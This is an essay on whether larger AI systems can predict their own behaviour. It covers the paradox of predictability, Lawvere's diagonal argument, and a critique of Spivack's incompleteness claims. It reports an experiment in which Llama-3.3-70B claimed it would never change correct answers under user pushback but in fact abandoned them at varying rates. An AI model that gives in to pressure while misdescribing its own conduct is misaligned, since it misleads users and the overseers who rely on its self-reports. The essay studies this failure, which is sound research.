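# Whether Scaling a System's Self-Model Removes Its Blind Spots About Its Own Behaviour

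## What a self-model is and what counts as a blind spot

A self-model is whatever in a system lets it describe or predict its own states or behaviour. People have one, and so do some machines. In 2006 the roboticists Bongard, Zykov and Lipson demonstrated a robot that inferred the shape of its own body and used the result to recover after damage. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cites this early example in its history of the idea. Chatbots have a self-model in a looser sense, because they will usually produce an answer when asked how they would act in some situation, and something inside them has to generate that answer.

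Every known self-model gets some things wrong or leaves them out. A system's blind spots are the questions about its own behaviour that it answers wrongly or cannot answer. People disagree about what happens to blind spots as systems grow. Some use mathematics to argue that a system of any size will have them, while others test experimentally whether larger systems predict their own behaviour better.

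Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide a concrete case in *Strangers to Themselves*. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects. After each answer, the user's next message insisted that a different option was correct, and the researchers counted how often the model then abandoned a correct answer. Separately, they described this situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. It answered 0 for every subject, but under actual pushback it abandoned correct answers at rates that varied by subject.

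They counted only answers that were right to begin with. This matters because a model that changes a wrong answer after an objection has corrected itself, which is what a user would want. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single rate of changed answers combines these corrections with capitulations.

So the model's account of itself was wrong. Would a larger model have given a better one?

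### Language models and what they predict about themselves

A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it piece by piece. It uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Developers train the network by running it on enormous amounts of text and adjusting the parameters until it predicts the next piece well. Later rounds of training turn it into an assistant that answers questions. In ordinary use, the parameters then stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, differ from one prompt to the next.

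Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It alters the model's parameters, so it can change behaviour on prompts that look nothing like those examples. Most chatbots also pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, and researchers often describe a model's behaviour as a rate for this reason.

A language model normally answers "would you change your answer?" with the same parameters it uses to answer a question about photosynthesis, rather than with a separate self-model built by its developers. Its reply may draw on what the training text contained about AI assistants, on finetuning examples, or on its current activations, and a correct reply does not show which. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a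 transformer, the network design behind most current language models, because its developers trained it to do so. It could do this without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey therefore requires a description to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have been different if the model's internal state had been different.

The easiest self-description to check is a self-prediction, a system's forecast of what it would do in a stated situation, because researchers can put the system in that situation and compare its behaviour with the forecast. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses deliberately small questions. One prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and a model might answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the same prompt and ask what the second character of the response would be. If the model would answer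 "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". They ask about a property of the response because, if asked for the whole response, the model could ignore everything before the quoted prompt and simply respond to it. Other questions ask whether the output would be an odd or even number, or whether it would favour the option that brings in more money.

Each of those questions is about one response to one prompt, whereas the question about pushback is about a rate over many conversations. A system could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other.

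Some questions also test more than self-knowledge. If a model is asked to predict whether it would answer a chemistry question correctly, the right prediction depends on chemistry as well as on the model's responses, as Blandfort and Pawar note about their own tests. A wrong prediction may show only that the model does not know the chemistry. Asking whether the model would change its answer avoids this problem, because that depends only on its responses.

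Scale means the number of parameters in a model; the "70B" in Llama-3.3-70B stands for 70 billion. Many companies keep this number secret, so researchers have to use substitutes. Blandfort and Pawar compare six small and mid-size models with three frontier models, which are among the most capable available, and also rank all nine by exam score. Lindsey compares successive releases of Claude, Anthropic's model series. These substitutes are rough. A new release usually differs from its predecessor in training as well as size, so an improvement may have little to do with the added parameters.

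### Three kinds of blind spot

A structural blind spot is one that a proof shows no self-model of a given kind can remove. Imagine a device with a red lamp and a green lamp that reads a forecast of which lamp it will light and then lights the other one. Either forecast will be false, no matter how much computing goes into choosing between them. A bystander who writes down a forecast and keeps it hidden from the device can be right every time. The obstacle is that the device sees the forecast, which is why the definition is limited to self-models of a given kind. In *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem*, Nova Spivack makes a much more general claim, that self-models of a certain mathematical form always leave out something about the system they belong to, whatever their size. The theorem behind this claim has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

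Other blind spots are avoidable, meaning that the system could answer the question but does not. The question about "Togo" is an example. The network that would produce the word also has to report its second letter, and a correct report is logically possible, but the report may still be wrong. *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* makes the same distinction in its theory of self-knowledge, between a structural part that no self-model can remove and a part that the self-model "could know but fails to compute".

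Blandfort and Pawar list the points between the researcher's question and the final score where an avoidable failure can occur. The question may be vague, or the model may interpret it differently than the researcher intended. The model may fail to reach the relevant information, or reach it and combine it badly. It may also have the information and give an answer that hides or distorts it. Several of these failures look identical from outside, because a sincere mistake and a consistent misreport can produce the same transcript. They still need different remedies, since a clearer question helps with vagueness but not with misreporting.

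A system can also have a systematic bias, meaning that its answers repeatedly err in the same direction. One wrong answer isn't enough to show this, so researchers subtract the measured rate from the predicted rate for each situation and average the results to get the signed bias. A negative figure means that the system understates the rate. Averaging the differences without their minus signs gives the mean absolute error, which is the typical size of a miss in either direction. The two measures can differ, as the invented figures below show for three systems with the same measured rates of abandoning correct answers.

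| Invented figures | Measured rate | System A predicts | System B predicts | System C predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Law | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 30% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Signed bias, in points | | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | | 20 | 10 | 13.3 |

System B is biased but still very informative. It ranks the subjects correctly, and anyone who knows its bias can add ten points to each prediction and recover every rate exactly. System C is unbiased, but it ranks the subjects backwards, so a worried user who relied on it would check the wrong subject. System A makes the same prediction for every subject, so it doesn't help distinguish a risky subject from a safe one. Blandfort and Pawar therefore score the ordering of the predictions separately from their level.

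Llama's answers about pushback have the pattern of System A. The error was avoidable, unlike a structural blind spot of the two-lamp sort, because the model made its forecast in one conversation and faced the pushback in others. The forecast was not there for it to contradict, so an answer of, say, 15% could have been correct. The error may also be part of a bias, but an answer of zero is weak evidence of one, because zero is the lowest answer on the scale and can only be wrong by being too low. To establish a bias, researchers need to see the same lean across many questions, and preferably across several models.

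### Three ways to measure a blind spot as a system grows

Enlarging a system may improve its self-model, but the system also does more, so there is more for the self-model to get wrong. Whether its blind spots have grown depends on whether we measure the number of facts the self-model misses, the share of all the facts that it misses, or its error on the questions people care about. The figures in this table are also invented.

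| Invented figures | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about its own behaviour | 100 | 1,000 |
| Number missed | 40 | 100 |
| Share missed | 40% | 10% |
| Questions people care about | 20 | 20 |
| Missed among those | 10 (50%) | 2 (10%) |

The larger system has two and a half times as many blind spots, but its self-model is far more accurate, both overall and about the behaviour that matters to its users.

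The share of all questions missed also doesn't measure the error on important questions. Suppose the larger system still misses 100 questions out of 1,000, but 15 of those are among the 20 that people care about. The share missed has dropped from 40% to 10% as before, but the error on the important questions has risen from 50% to 75%. Something like this would happen if a model became very good at forecasting the second letter of its replies but no better at forecasting whether it gives in to pressure.

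The number and share of questions a model gets wrong about itself both depend on which questions are included. Every possible prompt gives rise to a question about the second letter of the model's response, and if all of these are included, the share missed mostly reflects how well the model predicts that letter. Measuring the error on important questions avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which questions are important. Blandfort and Pawar chose behaviours that a developer would want to know about before releasing a model, including lying under pressure, discriminating between applicants, and breaking an airline's booking rules when a customer keeps pushing. Other people would choose different behaviours, which could change the conclusion about whether scale removes blind spots.

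Arguments about scale can switch unnoticed between the number of facts a self-model misses, the share it misses, and its error on important questions. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a finite physical system's self-model stays incomplete however far its intelligence increases. The system can store only a limited amount about itself, so some of its microscopic states must look identical from the inside, and two such states can develop differently later. If the argument is right, the number of missed facts never reaches zero and perfect self-prediction is impossible. But most of those facts concern physical detail that no chatbot user will ever ask about, and imperfect prediction can still be very good. The share missed and the error on important questions could still keep falling.

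As systems grow, their blind spots might grow, persist, shrink or vanish, and the answer may vary with the kind of blind spot and the measure used. Spivack holds that structural blind spots persist. Lindsey suggests that models' ability to report on their internal states may keep developing as the models improve, which would shrink some of the avoidable blind spots. Both can be right, since they concern different kinds of blind spot. Bias could follow a different pattern, and might even get worse in larger models if their training rewards flattering self-descriptions.

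"Vanish" is the hardest answer to defend. A single structural blind spot refutes it for every self-model of that kind, although the error on important questions could still fall to zero if they do not include the unanswerable one. Experiments cannot establish that blind spots vanish, because researchers can score a self-prediction only when the question has a right answer. A system could score perfectly on such questions and still face others, like the one about the two lamps, where every answer it could give is wrong.

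## Systems that can defy a prediction about themselves, from 1950

The device with two lamps comes from a debate about determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position and motion of every particle and could therefore calculate the whole future. Many readers concluded that everything in a deterministic world is predictable in principle. From 1950 several philosophers argued that this is false for a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. Their puzzle is called the paradox of predictability.

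### Popper and MacKay

The philosopher Karl Popper published *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* in 1950, expanding a talk that the Online Archive of California dates to November 1948. He defined prediction in terms of "physical predicting machines", as *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) recounts. Unlike Laplace's intellect, such a machine is part of the physical world, so we can ask whether it could predict itself. Popper thought it could not. His argument would hold even in a world that obeyed Newton's laws, as the London Review of Books noted when reviewing his later book *The Open Universe*.

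Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's paper. Two argue that a machine lacks the capacity to simulate itself, because it cannot describe its own act of describing and cannot hold enough information about itself. Rummens and Cuypers set these aside by imagining a predictor with unlimited capacity. The third draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper asks the machine to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this sort about the information it then holds. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and that this machine could easily predict its own response. They add that Popper himself seems to admit that his arguments are not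 fully convincing.

In 1960, the brain scientist Donald MacKay considered what happens when people are told a prediction of their own choice. Suppose your brain works like clockwork, and scientists with complete readings of it calculate what you will choose. If they tell you, hearing the prediction changes your brain to a state their calculation did not cover. They could recalculate to allow for this, but the new forecast would then depend on your hearing it and on how you took it. MacKay concluded that you cannot be bound to believe any forecast of your own choice before you have chosen, and he called the choice "logically indeterminate" until then.

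MacKay's argument relies on an unusual standard of truth. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he counted a forecast as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard or believed it. By that standard, no statement about anybody's future choice is true, even one that a scientist locks in a drawer and that matches what the person later does. Hearing a forecast can also change someone's brain without changing their choice. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears that he will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow and sees no good reason not to. His brain has registered the forecast, but he still helps fix the shed.

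### The contrarian device

The forecast fails every time only if the person has a reason to resist it. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes people who want to prove the predictor wrong, as they might in poker or war. A contrarian system learns of a prediction about itself and does the opposite. Scriven noted that this motive is easy to program into a computer, and in 1970 the physicists Landsberg and Evans described the simplest case, a machine that outputs 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

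The argument in the form that Rummens and Cuypers gave it has four premises:

1. The predictor must state a forecast P, either 0 or 1, at a set time before the system acts.
2. The forecast is correct only if P equals the system's action A, which is also 0 or 1.
3. The forecast reaches the system before it acts.
4. If a forecast reaches the system, the system does the opposite, so A = not-P.

A correct forecast would therefore require P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that.

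The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Anyone can make premise 4 true with two lamps and some wire, although it looks more doubtful than premise 3. Premise 4 also covers only what the system does if it receives a forecast, so it has no bearing on a forecast the system never receives.

Several of Scriven's early critics thought the outcome would depend on whether the predictor or the system calculated faster. The set time in premise 1 rules this out. Rummens and Cuypers answer that the predictor could succeed through speed only by waiting until the system had no time left to react, and a forecast made that late is hardly a prediction.

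None of the premises limits the predictor's knowledge or computing power. Suppose the predictor announces 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. It will then announce 0 and the system will do 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. Knowing this doesn't help the predictor make a correct announcement, because if it announced 1, the system would do 0.

Scriven wanted a stronger result that would also cover secret forecasts. In his version, nobody tells the system the forecast, but it has all the predictor's information and can work out what follows from it. If the information implied that the system would choose a certain option, the system would discover this and choose another. The information therefore cannot yield a correct forecast, even a secret one.

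In this version, which seems to do without premise 3, the system still gets the forecast, but by calculating it. To do that, it needs all the relevant information the predictor has and enough computing power to retrace the predictor's reasoning. If the predictor knows something relevant that the system doesn't, keeping the forecast secret can work again. Scriven points out that a contrarian can falsify at most one fewer predictor than it has options, so if two people make opposite forecasts about the two lamps, one of them will be right.

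### Forecasts that the system never sees

Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the initial conditions fix both the forecast P and the action A. For a predictor inside that world, requiring P to equal A adds a condition that the world may not satisfy. An observer outside the world makes a separate forecast, P\*, which nothing inside the world can react to, so P\* can be set equal to A. For example, if the inside predictor announces 0 and the system does 1, the outside observer's forecast is 1.

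Real predictors are always part of the world, but their influence on the event they predict can be negligible. An astronomer who calculates Jupiter's orbit, for example, exerts only a tiny gravitational pull on the planet. Rummens and Cuypers say that in such a case the predicted event is, for all practical purposes, causally uncoupled from the act of predicting. The same is true when a bystander hides a forecast from the two-lamp device.

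Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, also argues that hidden and revealed forecasts differ because a revealed forecast can interfere with what it predicts. Ismael adds that, because nothing travels faster than light, some of the influences on tomorrow's events cannot have reached us today. No predictor inside the world can therefore gather everything that fixes a future event in time to prevent that event.

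Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that a system's ability to defy a prediction does not depend on the predictor's ignorance, and gives an example in which the predictor knows everything relevant. A row of dominoes is about to topple. A heavy block can go in a near slot, where it props up the last domino, or in a far slot, where it lets the domino fall. The predictor must announce "it will fall" by putting the block in the near slot, or "it will stand" by putting it in the far slot, so either announcement makes itself false.

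Syrakos then restates the instruction without the word "predict". The predictor must either put the block in the near slot and have the domino fall, or put the block in the far slot and have the domino stand. Nobody would be surprised to fail at that or think that more knowledge might help. On this account, the device shows only that one cannot predict something while acting so as to falsify the prediction.

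Syrakos seems right about what makes the device work. The limit that Ismael finds in relativity may be real, but the device would defeat even a predictor that was not subject to that limit. Ismael's own analysis of the device supports this, since it allows the predictor any amount of information, time and computing power. Neither account gives any reason to think that a forecast must fail if the system never receives it.

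Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, a preprint posted in July 2025, argues that this misses the more basic case, in which predictor and predicted are the same agent, so the forecast can't be hidden from the agent it describes. In Takács's adaptation of MacKay's clockwork brain, Peter has a complete description of his own brain and the laws that govern it, and a computer that works out what he will decide. Reading the answer on a monitor changes his brain, so the description he started from is out of date, and Takács argues that the correct forecast is now different. The same thing happens if he calculates again and reads the new answer.

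Takács concludes that Peter's forecast stops being accurate once he learns of it, and that self-prediction is "objectively impossible". But the argument shows only that Peter's calculation started from a brain state that has since changed, not that his decision will change. If Peter was going to order the paella and is content to read that he will, the forecast is still correct. Self-prediction would fail every time only if Peter also acted against every forecast he read.

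A system can also make a forecast about itself and then act without access to it. For example, Llama's forecast about pushback was absent from the conversations in which it received pushback. A person, by contrast, usually can't arrange to act without having made his prediction about himself.

Takács also draws on the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who derives the paradox from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Gijsbers concludes that a predictor will fail if the system can run the same procedure, even if the forecast is never revealed. This generalises Scriven's secret version and is a kind of diagonal argument. Syrakos replies that Turing's result concerns what a program will do over unlimited time, whereas the paradox is about an event at a known moment, such as which lamp lights at noon. Syrakos accepts that no physical system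 can fully predict itself, but for reasons of capacity that apply even when the system is not contrary.

### Announcements that come true

A system can react to a forecast without making it false. If there are two options, 0 and 1, a system can follow only four rules: always do 0, always do 1, match the forecast, or do the opposite. Only the last rule makes every forecast wrong. Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic, especially once forecasts can be probabilities, in expecting that the predictor's equation will generally have no solution when the action depends on the forecast.

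In 1954, before Scriven wrote, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast of a price or an election could be correct even though people react to it. They concluded that it could if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in behaviour. The correct forecast is then a fixed point, a prediction that stays true after the system reacts to it.

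The proof is short for a single probability. Let p be the announced probability and f(p) the probability with which the system then acts. The gap f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, the gap must therefore be 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and an announcement of that p is correct.

Suppose we tell a system that it will refuse a request with probability p, and it then refuses with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. The system resists forecasts, since the higher the probability we announce, the less likely it is to refuse. We can still find a correct forecast by solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. If we announce 0.5, the system refuses with probability 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

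No announced probability p can be correct for a system that always refuses when p is at most 0.5 and never refuses when p is higher. The true probability of refusal is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Because it jumps between these values as p passes 0.5, it never equals p.

| Announced probability of refusal | Gradual system | Threshold system | Threshold system with a fair coin at 0.5 |
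|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | **0.5** | 1 | **0.5** |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A correct announcement becomes possible again if the system randomises at the threshold. If it tosses a fair coin when the announced p is exactly 0.5, it refuses with probability 0.5 and the forecast is true. The coin has to be fair, because a system that refused with probability 0.7 at that point would still have no correct p. A more robust fix is to make the probability of refusal fall smoothly from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. The reaction is then continuous, so the proof guarantees a fixed point between those values.

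Here the system itself has to randomise, and a determined contrarian would have no reason to. Scriven thought a contrarian could defeat forecasts of percentages as easily as forecasts of single choices. If told that it will pick from some set of options r% of the time, it picks from them (100 − r)% of the time. But that rule is continuous, and a forecast of 50% comes true. To defeat every percentage forecast, the contrarian's rule needs a jump like the one in the threshold system.

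Scriven did find a plausible jump in elections. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but some of them will desert if a poll shows the candidate winning. If the deserters make up 5% of the electorate, any forecast above 50% produces a vote of 47%, and any forecast of 50% or less leaves the vote at 52%, so no forecast is correct. If only 1% would desert, the pollster can announce 51% and be right. Simon's assumption of continuity is therefore a claim about how people behave, and it may fail at the point where the forecast winner changes.

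Even where a fixed point exists, the predictor has to find it. One method is to guess, work out how the system would react to that forecast, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. For the gradual system above, a first guess of 0.9 leads to 0.18, then 0.756, then about 0.295, and the guesses slowly close in on 0.5. With Scriven's (100 − r)% rule, a first guess of 90% leads to 10%, then back to 90%, and so on forever, even though 50% is correct. Endless revision therefore doesn't prove that no correct forecast exists, although Syrakos describes a computer that gets stuck in the same way over the dominoes, where there is none.

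A true probability may also be less useful than it sounds. An announced probability of 0.5 matches how often the gradual system refuses, but it does not help predict whether the system will refuse next time.

### What a larger predictor gains

A larger predictor does no better against a system that receives its forecast and does the opposite, since any forecast it gives will be wrong. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves a related result for inference devices in general. Every such device fails to infer some function. If we add a second device designed to infer that function, the combined device will still fail to infer some other function. A second device that remains separate may still infer the function that the first cannot.

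The gradual system is different because a better predictor may be able to estimate how the system reacts and so find the announcement that comes true. More computing power also helps an observer who keeps the forecast private. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that self-reference cannot stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, if she has slightly more computing power than he does. But in Scriven's secret version, a contrarian that can calculate more can anticipate more of the forecasts about itself, so enlarging both predictor and contrarian need not favour the predictor.

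The obstacle does not arise if the system does not react to the forecast. The system then does the same thing, or does it equally often, whatever the predictor announces, so a correct forecast exists. Whether the predictor can find that forecast depends on how much information and computing power it has.

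## The diagonal argument and the claim that scaling cannot help, from 1969

The two-lamp device makes a forecast false by doing the opposite of what was forecast. Since the nineteenth century, mathematicians have used the same trick to show that certain lists can never be complete, and in 1969 F. William Lawvere found a single theorem behind many of their proofs. In 2026 the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack used a version of this theorem to argue that a self-model cannot become complete by growing. The theorem is correct and has a three-line proof, but it is much harder to draw a conclusion about AI systems from it.

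### Lawvere's theorem

Lawvere worked in category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. His examples included Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every set of whole numbers and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) restated the result using only sets and functions.

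The diagonal argument starts with a system that has several possible states, and a table with one row and one column for each state. The entry in row a and column b, written s(a, b), is how the system represents state b when it is in state a. The entries might be 0 and 1, meaning "no" and "yes". The argument also needs a function f on the possible entries that has no fixed point, meaning that f(y) never equals y. If the entries are 0 and 1, f swaps them.

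Now take each state's entry about itself, s(a, a), and apply f to it. The result is the diagonal function, d(a) = f(s(a, a)), which gets its name because the entries s(a, a) lie along the table's diagonal. The theorem is that no row of the table equals d. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose some state r has d as its row. Then s(r, b) = f(s(b, b)) for every state b.
2. This must hold when b is r itself, so s(r, r) = f(s(r, r)).
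3. But f changes every entry, so this is impossible.

Lawvere stated the theorem in the other direction: if the rows of a table include every function from states to entries, then every f has a fixed point. The two statements are equivalent for sets, but the version with the missing row is the one that matters for self-models.

### A table with three states

Suppose a device has three states and its rows are 101, 001 and 110. The entries on the diagonal are in bold.

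| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of state 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Row of state 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Row of state 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Diagonal function | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal is 100, and flipping each digit gives 011. This differs from the first row in the first place, the second row in the second place, and the third row in the third place, so it is not one of the table's rows.

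We could try to fix this by adding a fourth state whose row begins 011. Every state then needs an entry about the new state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of state 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row of state 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row of state 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| Row of state 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| New diagonal function | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new diagonal function also begins 011, so its first three places match the row we added. It differs in the fourth because there we flip the new state's entry about itself. Ending the new row with 1 would not have helped, since the diagonal function would then have ended with 0.

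With n states there are at most n different rows but 2ⁿ ways to assign 0 or 1 to the states, so at least 2ⁿ − n of those assignments are missing from the rows.

| States | Rows, at most | Possible functions | Missing, at least | Share missing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 99% |

In this sense, a larger self-model leaves out more possible functions, and a larger share of them, but most of those functions are false descriptions of the system.

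The diagonal gives only one of the five functions missing from the three-state table. Yanofsky shows that other routes through a table also work. We can pick one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and flip them all. The result differs from every row at the entry we picked there. For example, the route from the top right corner to the bottom left gives 010, which is also missing. There are six such routes, and together they give all five missing functions. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in these theorems, and leaves the question open. For a finite table like this one it isn't needed, because three rows can't hold all eight possible functions.

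### Spivack's two theorems

In April 2026, Spivack's *Representational Incompleteness* applied the diagonal argument to what it calls parametric self-models. These are functions s that take two system states and return how the second looks from the perspective of the first, so they are tables of the kind above. Spivack proves that, for any f without a fixed point, the diagonal function is never a row of the table. Lean has checked the proof, which requires no assumptions about arithmetic, computation or the size of the system. Spivack applies the theorem to neural networks, formal theories, human minds and organisations.

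He then argues that scaling cannot help. Adding a row for the missing function enlarges the self-model but creates a new diagonal function that is also missing, as happened with the fourth state. *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem* says the missing function "always remains one step ahead." Relabelling the states doesn't help either. Spivack lists six other attempts to escape, including partial self-models and swapping one model for another, and says the formal work rules them out.

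Spivack's second theorem, which he calls the Reflective Fold Obstruction, relies on the fact that a process can never lose a property it starts with if every step preserves that property. For example, someone who starts at an even number and keeps adding two will never reach an odd one. Spivack applies this to a system's "semantic type", which is supposed to capture how deep its self-model can go. He holds that adding parameters or training for longer preserves the type, so a deeper self-model requires a "fold", a change of architecture that scaling cannot produce.

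Spivack says in *Full Abstracts* that a sufficiently expressive system lacks a "final, total, exact internal theory" of itself, but he doesn't claim that self-knowledge is hopeless. He writes that developers can make AI systems "dramatically more interpretable", and recommends aiming for partial accounts that someone can certify piece by piece. The limit he describes conflicts with the experimental work only if a useful self-model would need the missing function.

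### Is the theorem more general than Lawvere's?

Spivack calls his theorem "strictly more general" than Lawvere's because, he says, Lawvere needed a cartesian closed category. In such a category, one can form pairs of objects and treat the maps from one object to another as an object. Lawvere did write in that setting, but his proof doesn't depend on it. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, observe that the proof "only needs finite products", which means roughly that one can form pairs, and add in a footnote that even less is enough.

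The types and functions in Spivack's theorem allow pairs, so they are one of the many settings that Lawvere's argument covers. Spivack's theorem is the missing-row version of Lawvere's in that setting, and Yanofsky had already published the same statement for sets.

Spivack also misstates Lawvere's theorem as saying that, in any cartesian closed category, every map from an object to itself has a fixed point if the object has at least one point. He omits the condition that the table must list every function, and the statement is false without it. Higuchi (2026) gives a counterexample in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*. Ordinary sets form a cartesian closed category, but the function that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point.

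This doesn't make Spivack's theorem less true, but it means that the new part of his work is the application to self-models, and a computer check of the theorem cannot settle whether that application is right. Higuchi similarly points out that formally proving Lawvere's theorem for functions between types doesn't by itself verify every application of the theorem.

### Is the missing function anything the system does?

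As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to Spivack's argument. But Higuchi, a mathematician who works on diagonal arguments, says that any application of one must identify its table and justify its assumption about which functions the table represents. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) likewise notes that a shared diagonal step needs conditions showing that it is realised in each case.

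Suppose the entries in the three-state table describe whether the device lights its red lamp, and that it actually lights the lamp only in states 1 and 3. Its behaviour is then 101, which is the row of state 1, so in state 1 its self-model is right about all three states. The missing function, 011, is a false description of the device, so leaving it out does no harm.

We can also give every state the row 101. The self-model is then right about every state, whichever state the device is in. The theorem still applies, and the missing function is now 010, which is wrong about every state. So even a perfect self-model of the device's behaviour has a missing diagonal function.

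With entries of 0 and 1, the diagonal function describes the system's actual behaviour only if every state's entry about itself is wrong. This would be true of a system that reads its entry about its current state before acting and then does the opposite. Adding states won't remove that system's blind spot as long as it behaves the same way in the new states.

The theorem limits which functions appear as rows, but it doesn't limit what the system can calculate from the rows it has. Spivack could reply that the diagonal function still answers a real question about the self-model. In the table where every row is 101, that question is whether each state's entry about itself is 0. The answers are no, yes and no, written 010, and no row contains them. But a device that has the row 101 can work them out by flipping each entry. We could give the device extra entries for this question, and the enlarged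 table would also have a missing function, but we would again need a reason to think that function mattered.

Turing's halting problem is an example of such a reason. Number all the programs, and suppose that one program, H, always correctly determines whether program a will eventually stop when given the number b. We could then use H to write a contrary program. Given a number b, the contrary program uses H to check whether program b stops when given b, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. The contrary program also has a number, p, and H gives the wrong answer about what program p does when given p, so H cannot exist.

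The argument works because the contrary program must be on the list if H exists. Spivack's argument has no corresponding step. His theorem shows that the diagonal function is not a row, but gives no reason to think that the system performs this function or that a complete self-model must include it. The theorem holds for any square table, including one that records which of three colleagues trust one another. The missing row would list exactly the people who don't trust themselves, and its absence shows only that none of the three trusts exactly those people.

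The diagonal argument also does not prevent a system from containing a complete description of its own construction. Higuchi gives a short Python program that prints its own source text exactly, without opening the file that contains it. A system with a copy of its own code may still be unable to forecast its behaviour, because working out what the code will do can be hard or impossible. But since complete self-description is possible, any obstacle to forecasting must have some other cause.

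### Does a neural network have such a table?

Spivack describes the table in two ways. In the post on scaling, the first argument of s(a, b) is a system and the second is an input. In *Representational Incompleteness*, both arguments are states of the system. This matters because the diagonal uses s(a, a), which makes sense only if the same thing can be both arguments.

In the version with a system and an input, the system would presumably be a language model's parameters and the input would be a prompt. To get s(a, a), we would have to give the model its own parameters as a prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B that means 70 billion numbers, far more text than the model can take in at once. Blandfort and Pawar did not give Llama its own parameters when they asked it about pushback, although Spivack writes that s(a, a) is "exactly what happens in self-introspection".

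We can get around this by giving models names. Let the rows and columns both stand for the same set of language models, and let the entry in row a and column b be model a's forecast of whether model b will give in to pushback. The diagonal then contains each model's prediction about itself. The theorem applies to this table, so no model in the set makes the forecasts we get by reversing every self-prediction. If all the models are right about themselves, those reversed forecasts are all false, and no model is worse off for not making them.

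In the version where both arguments are states, the states could be patterns of activations. Each pattern would need a row with an entry for every possible pattern. Most entries would presumably be blank, because a model answering a question about photosynthesis would not represent what it would do in most of its other states. The theorem still applies, because we can treat "no answer" as a third kind of entry and let f turn "yes" into "no" and everything else into "yes". Yanofsky uses the same trick to show that calling the liar sentence meaningless, rather than true or false, does not remove the paradox.

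Spivack is right that the diagonal argument covers partial self-models. But a mostly blank self-model has much more serious gaps than its missing diagonal function, and scaling may well fill some of those gaps.

In the abstract of his survey for AI researchers, Spivack separates the mathematics from its interpretation, stating that "AI-facing gloss and motivation are not additional theorem statements" unless he has tagged them as extracted from a theorem. Lean can check that a function is missing from a table, but showing that a particular neural network has the table would take evidence about the network.

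### Probabilities and other restrictions

Language models behave partly at random, so the entries in a realistic table might be probabilities. The most natural way to reverse a probability p is Scriven's rule, 1 − p, but this leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the theorem no longer applies and the reversed diagonal can be a row of the table.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row of state 1 | **0.8** | 0.3 |
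| Row of state 2 | 0.2 | **0.5** |
| 1 minus the diagonal | 0.2 | 0.5 |

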